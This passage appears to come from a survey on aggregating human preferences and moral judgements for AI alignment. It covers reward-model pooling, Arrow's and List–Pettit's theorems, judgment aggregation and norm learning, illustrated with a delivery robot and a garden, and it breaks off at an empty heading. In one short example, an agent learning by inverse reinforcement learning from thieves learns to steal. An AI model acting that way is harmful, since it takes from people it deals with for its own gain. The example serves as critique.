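Everyone prefers C′ to C, the larger group for the extra quiet and the smaller group for the reduced garden crossing. The pooled model can't separate these reasons. Voters split 60–40 between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, so the best fit gives the three routes evenly spaced scores of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A weight of 0.27 on gardens and roughly 0 on quiet produces these scores. C′ then scores slightly less than C because it crosses slightly less garden. The unanimous votes for C′ barely affect the fit, since the two routes are almost identical.

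The theorem covers much more than Bradley–Terry. A loss function measures how badly a model fits, and here it depends on how strongly the model favours the option the voter rejected. Linear rewards can break both axioms if the loss can fall below its value for a tie and is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing.

Ge and colleagues also propose a remedy called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, or LCPO. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the option with the most majority victories among those that some set of weights could put there, and it never ranks an option above one that every voter prefers to it. Rawat simulated both methods on the six options, with between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons per pair and 30 runs at each size. The results at 2,000 were:

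| Method | Runs that broke Pareto optimality | Runs that broke majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 100% | 100% |
| LCPO | 0% | 0% |

Pooling's violation rates rose towards 100% as the number of comparisons increased. But these rates don't measure how common the problem is in practice, because the simulation used the theorem's counterexample. Both methods also ranked route A first, so an agent that always took the top option would have behaved the same under either method.

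Keeping a separate model for each voter avoids the Pareto failure. If every voter scores C′ above C, then C′ also has the higher average score. The voters' true weights average 0.2 for gardens and 0.6 for quiet, which produces the ranking A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. This ranking satisfies both axioms, but it is identical to the larger group's ranking and matches the preferences of the other 40% of voters only on the one pair everyone agrees about.

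### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in the middle of the twentieth century that no voting rule can have every property one might want. Suppose that there are at least three options and that voters may rank them in any order. Then no rule can always turn the voters' rankings into one collective ranking and meet all three of these conditions:

- It satisfies Pareto optimality.
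- It has no dictator, meaning no voter whose preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Pooling violated the last condition, independence, in the garden example. The garden ranked ahead of the road when they were the only two options, but adding waiting, which no resident ranked first, moved the road ahead of the garden. LCPO must also violate independence in some cases.

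The theorem doesn't make all aggregation arbitrary, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Pooling can override a unanimous vote, but the theorem doesn't make this failure inevitable, since LCPO avoids it. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets every condition. It also doesn't apply if voters' rankings follow a pattern that prevents cycles, for example when the options lie along a scale and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite.

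Arrow's theorem also concerns only rules that use rankings alone. Averaging the voters' scores satisfies Pareto optimality, has no dictator, and orders any two outcomes using only the scores for those two. The theorem doesn't rule this out because averaging uses strength of preference, but then somebody has to decide how to compare strength of preference between people, and voters have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a designer can remove this incentive by holding a separate vote on each choice the system will face and counting only which option each person prefers. That discards the information about strength, so a lukewarm majority can again outvote a minority that cares much more.

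### Building the voting rule into the loss

Three proposals from 2026 make the aggregation rule explicit. The least disruptive, *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026), keeps pooled training and changes only the loss. Its losses are designed to imitate particular voting rules. One imitates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. In the garden example, the order garden, road, wait contradicts 4 of the 15 answers, while road, garden, wait contradicts 5, so the Kemeny rule agrees with the majority.

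For a voter who preferred x to y, their "soft Kemeny" loss is

1 / (1 + e^((r(x) − r(y))/τ))

As τ shrinks towards 0, the loss on each comparison approaches 0 if the rewards rank the two options as the voter did and 1 if they don't, so the total approaches the number of comparisons where the two rankings differ. Under Bradley–Terry, the loss on a comparison instead keeps growing as the rejected option's reward rises further above the chosen option's. Capping the loss makes it non-convex, so Ge and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. It also makes the loss almost flat for large errors, so training does little to correct them.

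The evidence for An and colleagues' "soft Copeland" loss is weaker. They prove that it favours the majority's choice on any single pair, but note that Bradley–Terry does too. At its sharpest, and summed over many voters, the loss gives a large majority more weight than a narrow one. The Kemeny rule does the same, but under the Copeland rule the size of a majority makes no difference.

They tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate reward for each option. Bradley–Terry often missed the Condorcet winner when the data mixed groups with different preferences, but soft Kemeny always found it. The experiments used no human judgements and no rewards built from shared features, so they don't show how the losses would behave in a working system.

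### Juries of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) returns to individual models but combines them by voting instead of averaging. A language model proposes several responses, and a jury of personal reward models votes by ranking them. To keep the models easy to build, all the jurors share a small set of basic reward functions, and each juror has its own weights on them. When a society's values change, the developer can recruit new people, fit their weights from a few comparisons and add them to the jury without relearning the basic functions. Because jurors submit rankings, those who answer more consistently gain no extra influence.

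Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Their weights on six moral values, such as care, authority and purity, were her own assumptions. She drew 200 juries of 30 for each condition and had them choose responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in 7 of 9 cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, they did so in only 1 of 3. On marriage, for instance, the Borda and Copeland rules chose one response, while plurality and instant-runoff voting chose another. (Plurality counts first choices. Instant-runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.)

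In the Moral Machine system the rules could not disagree like this, because they all applied to a single averaged model. Here the developer has to choose one and defend the choice. Freedman prefers instant-runoff because language models tend to produce clusters of near-identical responses, and adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the result under that rule. The result also depends on which jurors happen to be drawn. Under instant-runoff, the option that won most often on marriage did so with only 41% of the mixed juries.

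### Giving minorities a proportional share

A developer may still want one fixed set of weights, which anyone can inspect and which treats every case the same way. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for fixed weights that represent minorities in proportion to their size. By their standard, a group with 30% of the voters should agree with the collective ranking on at least 30% of pairs, on average over many cases.

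Ordinary averaging can fail this test completely. If 60% of voters have one set of weights and 40% have the exact opposite, the minority loses on every pair. The proposed alternative, the angular mean, treats each voter's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest total squared angle to all of them. For the two opposed groups, that direction is 72° from the majority and 108° from the minority. Two directions 180° apart disagree on every pair, so the chosen direction agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%.

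The angular mean also helps Feffer and colleagues' 30% minority. When that minority disagreed with the majority on five cases in six, it won only about 13% of disputes under averaging. The two groups' weights are then 150° apart, and the angular mean lies 45° from the majority's, so the minority wins 45/150, or 30%, of disputes. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean always meets their standard if the features of the options are equally likely to point in any direction. The proof assumes voters' true weights are known, so it doesn't address exaggeration or errors in learning.

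The choice between ordinary and angular averaging often made almost no difference on real data. In a Moral Machine dataset with 137 sets of voter weights, the two means were 0.03° apart, and even the worst-served voter agreed with about 81% of the collective ordering. The results differed noticeably only when the researchers kept just the two features that divided voters most. The worst-served voter then agreed with about 0.3% of the ordering under ordinary averaging and 1.4% under the angular mean. Both figures are small because the guarantee entitles one voter in 137 to only 0.7%. It therefore gives very little protection to someone with unusual views, though it can give a lot to a large group with shared values.

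A more flexible rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, raised the worst-served voter's agreement to about 22%. It fills the ranking one place at a time by Borda count. After each choice, it reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to the winner's score. In exchange, the developer gives up fixed weights, so the ranking of two options can depend on which others are available.

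## When majority judgements contradict one another

Voters who rank delivery routes may put them in any order they like. Voters who judge norms have less freedom, because the answer to one question can settle the answer to another. Suppose that the five people in the garden example vote on three statements:

- P: The garden is private.
- R: The robot must not cross private ground.
- C: Crossing the garden is wrong.

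The residents agree that C is true exactly when P and R are both true. Residents 1 and 2 accept all three statements. Residents 3 and 4 think the garden is private but see no harm in a robot crossing private ground. Resident 5 objects to robots on private ground but believes this garden is common land.

| Residents | P | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | Yes | No | No |
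| 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 3–2 |

Each resident's answers are consistent, but the majority judgements contradict one another. By majority vote, the garden is private, the robot must not cross private ground, and the robot may cross the garden.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 for courts with several judges. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges can accept each point while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

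*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) defines terms for such votes. The agenda is the set of statements to vote on, together with their negations. A voter's judgement set is the set of agenda statements the voter accepts. It is consistent if all its statements can be true together, and complete if, for each statement on the agenda, it includes either the statement or its negation.

The contradiction in the garden example comes from three statements, P, R and "not C". Any two can be true together, but not all three. Two majorities always share at least one voter, so consistent voters cannot produce majorities for two statements that directly contradict each other, but three majorities may have no voter in common. Here residents 1 to 4 support P, residents 1, 2 and 5 support R, and residents 3 to 5 support "not C", so no resident belongs to all three groups. Majority voting can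 produce a contradiction whenever an agenda contains three or more statements that are inconsistent only when all are taken together. The Condorcet cycle is another example, since "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" cannot all be true, but any two can.

### Three ways to get an answer

The designer could use the premise-based rule, which puts only P and R to a vote and derives C from the results by logic. Both premises pass, so crossing is judged wrong and the robot keeps to the road, although three of the five residents don't object to its crossing.

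Under the conclusion-based rule, the residents vote only on C. C fails by 3 to 2, so the robot may cross. The group then has no collective view on whether the garden is private or whether robots may cross private ground.

A distance-based rule looks for a compromise, as the Kemeny rule does for rankings. It picks the consistent and complete judgement set that contradicts the fewest individual answers. The number of statements on which two judgement sets differ is called the Hamming distance between them. The garden has four possible outcomes:

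| Collective judgement | Distance from residents 1 and 2 | From residents 3 and 4 | From resident 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept P, R and C | 0 each | 2 each | 2 | 6 |
| Accept only P | 2 each | 0 each | 2 | 6 |
| Accept only R | 2 each | 2 each | 0 | 8 |
| Accept none | 3 each | 1 each | 1 | 9 |

The first two outcomes tie. One forbids crossing and the other permits it, so the designer's tie-breaking rule would decide the matter.

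The premise-based rule can reach a conclusion that everyone rejects, although it may look like the natural choice for an agent that is supposed to follow norms. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so every premise wins by 2 to 1 and the rule approves a sacrifice that all three workers oppose.

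Somebody also has to decide which statements are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. A resident who is certain that crossing does no harm might reason backwards and conclude that R is too strict. The choice affects the outcome under a sequential rule, which takes the statements in a fixed order, accepts the majority's answer to each, and uses logic to fill in any answer that the earlier ones have settled. If the designer starts with P and R, the group concludes that crossing is wrong. If C and P come first, the group concludes that crossing is fine and must reject R, which three of the five accept. If C and R come first, it must instead reject P, which four of the five accept.

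Sometimes the order in which a group decides questions depends only on when they happen to come up. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Similarly, if a company polls residents about its robots a few questions at a time, the earlier results could limit which later ones it can accept without contradiction.

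### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing majority voting with some other threshold doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that when an agenda contains two independent statements and their conjunction, as the garden's does, no aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgement sets that are individually complete, consistent and closed under logic.
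- Anonymity: swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result.
- Systematicity: the collective answer on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- Collective rationality: the collective judgement set is complete and consistent, and it includes everything on the agenda that follows from what it accepts.

The proof uses three residents. One accepts P, R and C, one accepts only P, and one accepts only R, so P, R and "not C" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the rule must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, it has rejected "not C", so completeness requires it to accept C. But C implies P, which the rule has rejected.

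For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add residents in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who accepts nothing. Groups of even size are simpler, because a tie between C and "not C" would force the rule to accept both or neither.

The theorem has the same form as Arrow's theorem about rankings, and it is useful in the same way, because it shows what a designer gives up with each remedy:

| Remedy | Result in the garden | Condition given up |
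|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Crossing is wrong | Systematicity |
| Vote on the conclusion | Crossing is fine, with no view on P or R | Completeness |
| Minimise total distance | Tie | Systematicity |
| Require more than two-thirds | The garden is private, with no view on R or C | Completeness |
| Let one person decide | Depends on the person | Anonymity |
| Rely on voters who line up | Does not apply to these residents | Universal domain |

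The two-thirds threshold depends on the largest set of statements that are inconsistent only when taken together. If that set has k members, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the voters always keeps the accepted statements consistent, because an inconsistent set could be accepted only if at least one voter accepted every statement in it. Here k is 3. Only P exceeds this threshold, with 80% support, so the accepted statements still don't settle whether the robot may cross.

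The remedy in the fifth row is less drastic if the decider rules only when the majority's answers contradict one another. The garden's owner would be an obvious choice of decider, at least for readers who agree with Sen that some decisions belong to particular people.

The final row refers to a result in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002). Suppose that an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every statement, and because that person's judgements are consistent, so are the majority's. The garden's residents can't form such a line, but they could if resident 5 also rejected R. The majority would then accept P and reject both R and C, which is the judgement of residents 3 and 4. Discussion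 might bring a group closer to this pattern, though List treats that as an empirical question whose answer will vary from group to group.

Later theorems need weaker conditions. Systematicity combines independence, which means that only the votes on a statement affect its result, and neutrality, which means that every statement is treated the same way. List reports a theorem by Pauly and van Hees in which dropping anonymity leaves only dictatorships. On agendas with denser logical connections, independence without neutrality also leaves only dictatorships if the rule must respect unanimous votes.

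The garden's agenda isn't that dense, so a rule with independence and no dictator does exist. Under one such rule, the group accepts each of P, R and C only if everyone does. This is always consistent, because everyone accepts C exactly when everyone accepts both P and R. The rule gives up neutrality, since accepting a proposition takes unanimity but one vote is enough to reject it, so a single dissenter could block any prohibition. In the garden it would permit crossing on the grounds that the garden isn't private, which four of the five residents believe is false.

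Asking only about what must or may be so, and leaving out plain facts such as P, is not guaranteed to avoid these results. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) shows this with a model in which every statement on the agenda contains an operator for necessity or possibility, and the logical connections come from the arrangement of a ring of possible worlds. In this model, a rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection alike must still be a dictatorship. However, the statements concern necessary truth rather than duty, and they repeat operators ("necessarily, necessarily p") in a way that no survey of residents would. The result therefore doesn't show that realistic votes on duties will have the same problem.

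### Protecting the worst-off voter

The distance-based rule adds up everyone's disagreements, so a large group can outweigh a small one. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two rules based on how individual voters fare. MaxHam minimises the distance between the outcome and the voter who disagrees with it most. MaxEq minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied voters.

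Neither MaxHam nor MaxEq gives the delivery robot a single outcome. Accepting all three statements, accepting only P, and accepting only R each leave the unhappiest resident at distance 2, so these three outcomes tie under MaxHam. Under MaxEq, all four outcomes tie, each with a gap of 2.

The result under both rules depends only on which judgement sets people submit, not on how many people submit each one. If a thousand residents accepted P, R and C and one accepted only R, the result would be the same as with one resident on each side. This protects a lone dissenter from being outvoted, but it also gives one eccentric as much influence as everybody else combined.

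Pursuing equality can also produce strange outcomes. In this last example, MaxEq picks "accept only P" because it contradicts both camps on exactly two statements, even though one of those is R, which everyone accepts. Botan and colleagues use the same two judgement sets as an illustration but list different winners, which don't fit their own definitions. In another of their examples, with six statements, one outcome contradicts the first voter once and the second voter three times. MaxEq instead picks an outcome that contradicts each of them four times. Equal dissatisfaction is a poor goal for an agent if everybody would prefer the less equal result.

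### Misreporting a premise

The premise-based rule also gives voters a reason to lie. Resident 5 thinks the robot may cross, but the rule forbids it. If resident 5 pretends to reject R, R fails by 3 to 2 and the robot may cross. Resident 5 can also change the result of the distance-based rule by submitting the same answers as residents 3 and 4, which reduces the total for "accept only P" from 6 to 4 and breaks the tie in favour of crossing. In a vote on C alone, nobody gains by misreporting.

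As List recounts, Dietrich and List proved that a rule is immune to this kind of manipulation if and only if it satisfies independence and never counts extra support for a statement against that statement. The most popular way around the impossibility theorem is to give up independence, which gives people an incentive to lie about their judgements.

Voters can manipulate the egalitarian rules, MaxHam and MaxEq, by exaggerating. Suppose there are six statements and the only consistent positions are to accept none of them, the first two, the first three or all six. If one voter accepts none and another accepts the first three, both rules choose the first two. But if the second voter claims to accept all six, both rules choose the first three, which is that voter's real judgement. Botan and colleagues prove that under MaxHam nobody can gain by not voting or by reporting the exact opposite of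 their real judgements, but MaxEq does not guarantee either of these.

This matters more when residents vote on a robot outside their own homes than when paid annotators answer a few hundred questions each. Unlike the residents, the annotators have little idea which premise has a close vote and little stake in the result.

### Premises taken from Reddit arguments

The largest recent attempt to combine people's reasons instead of their verdicts uses the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Commenters say that the poster is at fault, the poster is not, everyone is or nobody is, and they usually explain why. After 18 hours, the forum adopts the verdict of the comment with the most upvotes.

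Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, chose 600 posts on which commenters were sharply divided. They had the language model GPT-5.1 read each top-level comment and record four yes-or-no judgements about the poster: whether they caused harm, whether they meant to, whether they showed empathy and whether they apologised. The model also scored the quality of the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 in five respects. For harm and intent, a comment's weight is

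(justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

For empathy and apology, scores for ethical principle and fairness replace the first two. Weights can therefore range from 2 to 50, so one comment can count as much as 25 others.

A program called Z3 then looks for the set of answers that contradicts the least total weight, a problem known as weighted maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. A fixed table then turns the four answers into a verdict. The poster is not at fault if there was no harm, and is at fault if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, nobody is at fault if the poster showed empathy or apologised, and otherwise everyone is.

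The researchers gave the solver no rules connecting the four questions, so it can settle each one separately by choosing the answer with more weight behind it. Adding up the weights would give the same result. The method is in effect a premise-based rule with unequal votes, and its verdicts are coherent because of the table. The method does not use the commenters' own verdicts, so if most of the weight is behind "harm" and most is behind "intent", the verdict is that the poster is at fault, even if hardly any commenter thinks so.

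The method's verdict differed from Reddit's in 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%. Most of these verdicts changed from "not at fault" to "at fault". In one case, the poster had called a man a creep and slammed a door on him. The most popular replies excused this, but several better-argued ones pointed out that the post described the man as autistic.

Munir and colleagues take the 62% as a sign that popular voting rewards weak arguments, but they compared their method with the single most upvoted comment, not with the commenters' majority verdict. They also selected posts for disagreement, where almost any change of rule will change many verdicts. They didn't test a simple count of the commenters' verdicts or a version with equal weights, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the weights, the table or the language model. The table may account for some of the new severity,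 because it assigns blame to the poster for all intentional harm and has no separate question about whether the harm was justified.

More encouragingly, human reviewers agreed with the method's verdict on 86% of 50 posts, without seeing Reddit's verdict or the answers behind the method's own. If Reddit and the method also disagreed on 62% of these posts, the reviewers must have sided with the method against Reddit on at least 48% of the posts. With only 50 posts, the true agreement rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 74% to 93%. Each post had one reviewer, from a small and fairly uniform pool, so the study couldn't measure how often reviewers would agree with one another. Munir and colleagues describe the result as a consistency check, not as proof that the verdicts are right.

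Errors can also enter before aggregation. People who checked GPT-5.1's reading of 400 comments accepted 81% of the results. In 7% of cases, the model had applied a judgement to the wrong person, an error that neither the weights nor the solver can correct.

### Consistent norms or consistent verdicts

The robot at the garden gate needs only a yes or no on C, which a vote of the five residents can always supply. It could act on that vote even if the residents had no collective view about property. This is the best argument for the conclusion-based rule, and the rule may be good enough for an agent that faces a single, familiar decision.

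The weakness appears if everyone agrees that the next garden is private. Residents 1, 2 and 5 now judge crossing wrong, so the majority forbids it by 3 to 2, although the same five people permitted crossing the first garden. Most residents consider both gardens private, and the robot's map may record them identically. An agent trained on the verdicts would have opposite labels for what looks like the same situation. With a collective view on R, it would have had the same answer for both gardens.

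Consistent norms also let people challenge a decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group's judgements must be consistent if others are to contest its decisions and hear a justification. If the company agreed that the first garden was private and that robots must not cross private ground, but sent the robot across anyway, the garden's owner could fairly complain.

Even when people vote only on actions, the majority verdicts can conflict. Written norms can conflict too, but an author could notice the conflict while writing them. Suppose three residents vote on three demands: deliver the parcel today, keep off the garden, and keep off the road, where children are playing. One resident wants a delivery by road, one wants a delivery through the garden, and one would rather wait until tomorrow. Each demand wins by 2 to 1, but the robot cannot satisfy all three. The designer could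 avoid this by having the residents vote on whole plans, but that brings back the problem of ranking options, and here each plan would get one vote.

Some contradictions disappear once the facts are settled. The land registry can settle P, so voting on it only adds error. If the registry shows that the garden is private and the residents believe it, resident 5 will accept C as well. The residents will then judge crossing wrong by 3 votes to 2, in agreement with the majorities for P and R. If the garden is common land, all five will agree that the robot may cross. Checking the registry won't resolve the case of the three residents and their parcel, because they don't disagree about any fact.

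## What kinds of norm can be learned from judgements of cases

After the residents vote on one garden, the robot will pass hundreds of others that nobody has voted on. It needs a rule for how to act in those, and several different rules will fit any small set of verdicts.

Suppose that everyone agrees about two cases. The robot was wrong to drive over the flower beds, uninvited, while the owner dozed in a deckchair. It did nothing wrong when it went past on the road. The residents might object to trespass, to damaged plants or to startling the owner, and each of these rules gives the right verdict in both cases. They disagree only in new ones:

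| New case | Trespass rule | Damage rule | Startling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes a paved path through the garden without permission while the owner is out | Wrong | Fine | Fine |
| The owner invites the robot in and watches it crush a flower bed | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| The owner has agreed to crossings, and the robot rolls up behind them on the path | Fine | Fine | Wrong |

Three yes-or-no features (permission, damage, fright) make eight kinds of case. A rule classifies each kind as wrong or fine, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and 64 of them fit the two verdicts. Six more verdicts, one for each remaining kind of case, would identify the rule. But with 20 features there are more than a million kinds of case, and no survey could cover them. A learning method therefore has to favour some rules over others before it is given any verdicts. The Moral Machine system did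 this by scoring every outcome as a weighted sum of its features.

Asking people for their reasons would narrow the choice faster, but stated rules have gaps too. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. Read literally, the ban keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but lets in drones. Few people would apply it that way, because they know what it is for. Awad and colleagues expect written rules to fail in unusual cases that the wording is too general to handle, and learned rules to fail when an exception looks very different from anything in the training data. Arnold and Scheutz (*Understanding the spirit of a norm*) argue that neither logic-based nor data-based methods had considered how to capture a norm's spirit.

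### Bans and their exceptions

The easiest norm to learn bans an action in a state, as F(cross | no consent) does. If the state shows whether the owner has consented, a penalty on single state–action pairs is enough. Subtracting 5 from the reward for entering the garden without consent reduces the shortcut's return from 6 to 1, which is below the road's 2. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, add that a condition such as "no consent" can hold in many states, so one norm can be more general than a reward for one state.

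A penalty can also allow for an exception, such as permission to cross when someone in the garden needs help, as long as the state indicates when the exception applies. The robot then receives the penalty only if it crosses when nobody needs help. Identifying the exceptions is the hard part.

Awad and colleagues studied exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. For the 2022 preprint of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, they recruited 407 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read scenarios set in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), outside a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). The person cutting in might have dropped a soup spoon, urgently need sugar because of diabetes, have a flight in 20 minutes or just want a sandwich.

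Participants said whether cutting in was acceptable, yes or no. They also rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off various people would be, including the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in line, and people in general if everyone in that situation did the same. Half gave their verdicts first and half gave their ratings first, but the order made no detectable difference.

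Support for cutting in varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, so no simple rule explained the verdicts. "Never cut in" would have produced a near-unanimous no in every scenario. "Cut in only if you don't want the main service" (at the deli, buying food) would have sorted the scenarios into two clear groups. The verdicts were most closely related to the rating about everyone doing the same. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect.

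Awad and colleagues conclude that people sometimes apply the rule against cutting in line without much thought and sometimes work out whether to override it, by considering the consequences or what everyone could agree to. The correlations fit this account but don't prove it, since approving of an action may lead people to rate its consequences more favourably. Verdicts at the airport also differed from those elsewhere, which the researchers attribute directly to the location. But the airport scenarios gave different reasons for cutting in, which could also explain the difference.

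Their model, called an SEP-net, has three layers. Scenario variables describe the place and the reason, evaluation variables hold the ratings, and a preference variable gives the verdict. A direct link from scenario to verdict represents quick rule-following, and a path through the ratings represents slower thought. In a 2025 summary of the study, the best version predicted 78.7% of answers correctly. It beat a random forest (77%) and a support vector machine (71%) but only tied with XGBoost, despite the summary's claim that the model outperforms standard machine-learning methods. The model also estimates people's ratings for each scenario from the training data, so the test is probably weak evidence of how well it would handle reasons for cutting in that nobody has yet judged.

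### Norms about a sequence of events

Some norms depend on what happened earlier. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, distinguish duties to keep something true until a deadline from duties to make something true at least once before then. The robot might have to stay off a lawn until the new grass has grown, or visit the owner before dark.

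A penalty on single state–action pairs can't express such a norm if the state leaves out the relevant past. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz show this with an abstract example of three states, which could be a depot, a junction and a customer's house in a row. One norm says that a robot that has been at the depot must go to the junction and then to the customer's house. Another says that a robot that has been at the customer's house must go to the junction and then not back to the house. The correct move at the junction depends on where the robot came from, which the state doesn't record.

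For any reward that depends only on the state and action, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well as every other policy, so no such reward can make alternating turns the uniquely best behaviour. Only a robot that tosses a coin at the junction breaks the norms half the time, though Arnold and colleagues say that any fixed policy does. A robot that always turns towards the customer makes one delivery and then shuttles between the house and the junction, so every later turn is wrong. One that always turns towards the depot never delivers anything.

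### What to do after a violation

A contrary-to-duty norm applies once an agent has broken another norm. For example, an agent that must not cross a garden may have a duty to tell the owner if it does. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a well-known example in which a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. Painting an inland fence white improves the situation, but the fence is still a violation. The seaside location is a true exception, so a fence there can be any colour.

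Confusing the two changes what an agent learns. Suppose that telling the owner takes one extra step, breaking the ban costs 5, and failing to tell the owner after a violation costs another 3. The returns are:

| Plan | No norm | "Do not cross unless you tell the owner" | "Do not cross; if you crossed, tell the owner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Garden, then tell the owner | 5 | 5 | 0 |
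| Garden, say nothing | 6 | 1 | −2 |

If telling the owner counts as an exception, the robot crosses the garden on every delivery and tells the owner each time. Under the contrary-to-duty norm, it stays on the road unless roadworks close the road and the parcel still has to be delivered, in which case it crosses the garden and then tells the owner.

After the delivery, the robot is in the same place whichever route it took. Penalizing silence there would also penalize a robot that had used the road, but without a penalty, a trespassing robot would have no reason to report. The state therefore needs to record whether the robot has committed a violation it hasn't yet reported. Recording only the crossing isn't enough, because the robot has nothing to report if the owner had consented.

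Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on a contrary-to-duty norm in a game about a travelling merchant. The merchant must keep out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it there, surrender its goods. The agent avoided danger when it could and otherwise surrendered its goods. But its state included whether it was under attack, so the test did not require memory.

These norms also affect what to ask people. Residents voting yes or no on a whole delivery might call it wrong if the robot crossed the garden, whether or not it told the owner afterwards. Asking them to compare the two cases would show which they consider worse. Demonstrations can miss the norm entirely, because people who never cross the garden never show what to do after crossing it.

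### Norms held only in a reward

Arnold and colleagues were responding to the idea of teaching machines human values through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the observed actions would be close to optimal. They argue that such a reward function misses norms about sequences and also gives no explicit reasons.

A person standing in a queue can explain that they want a ticket, or that this is how queues work, but a reward function contains no such explanation. Arnold and colleagues think that people judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and the alternatives an agent could have chosen, and that behaviour alone is a poor guide to these. For example, one person might help someone in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding their hand, which are different actions that follow the same norm. When an agent with a learned reward makes a mistake,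 there is also no stated principle for anyone to find and correct.

The method can also copy bad behaviour. In another of their examples, a shop charges 30 for a trinket worth 60 to the agent, and a thief pays a penalty of 100 if the shop catches them. Stealing is worth more on average than buying if the chance of being caught is below about 30%. An agent that learns from reward-seeking thieves will therefore learn to steal.

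*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested the memory problem on a simulated care robot. The robot should give care if the patient's last signal was consent, and withhold it if the last signal withdrew consent. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of giving either signal. The state shows any current signal and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. After observing 30 correct runs of 30 steps each, the inverse reinforcement learning agent chose the wrong action in 30–70% of steps in each of 500 trials.

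This apparently severe failure occurred on a task that doesn't need the extra memory the paper says it does. A robot could obey any signal it receives and otherwise repeat its previous action, which the state already records. This policy follows the norm perfectly from the first signal onwards, and a reward for the right action in each state would teach the robot to do this. The learner in the experiment seems to have failed because its reward depended only on which of six states it was in. Apart from the random signals, the robot's action determines the next state, so a reward of this kind favours the same action in every state. Always giving care, or never giving it, would be wrong about half the time. The example with the depot and the junction is better evidence for the memory problem.

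### Adding memory to the state

The most direct reply is to record more of the past. Neufeld and colleagues attach to each norm a small automaton that changes state as relevant events occur. For the garden, it could have two states, "nothing to report" and "report due". Crossing without consent switches it to "report due", and telling the owner switches it back. The agent's full state then combines its position with the automaton's state, so ordinary Q-learning can attach a penalty to leaving a report undone. This makes the learning problem larger. Ten norms with two memory states each could multiply the number of states by 1,024.

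In their method, the designers supply the norms. Kasenberg and colleagues object that an agent meant to learn unknown norms can't rely on this, because knowing which facts to record is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording everything doesn't work either, since an agent whose state includes its whole history never encounters the same state twice. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the agent could group morally similar histories, or split states that differ in a morally relevant way, but inverse reinforcement learning can't do either by itself.

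The objection is strong when the only evidence is behaviour, but weaker when people give moral judgements, because a designer can ask them what would change their verdict and add those facts to the state.

### Learning explicit rules from examples

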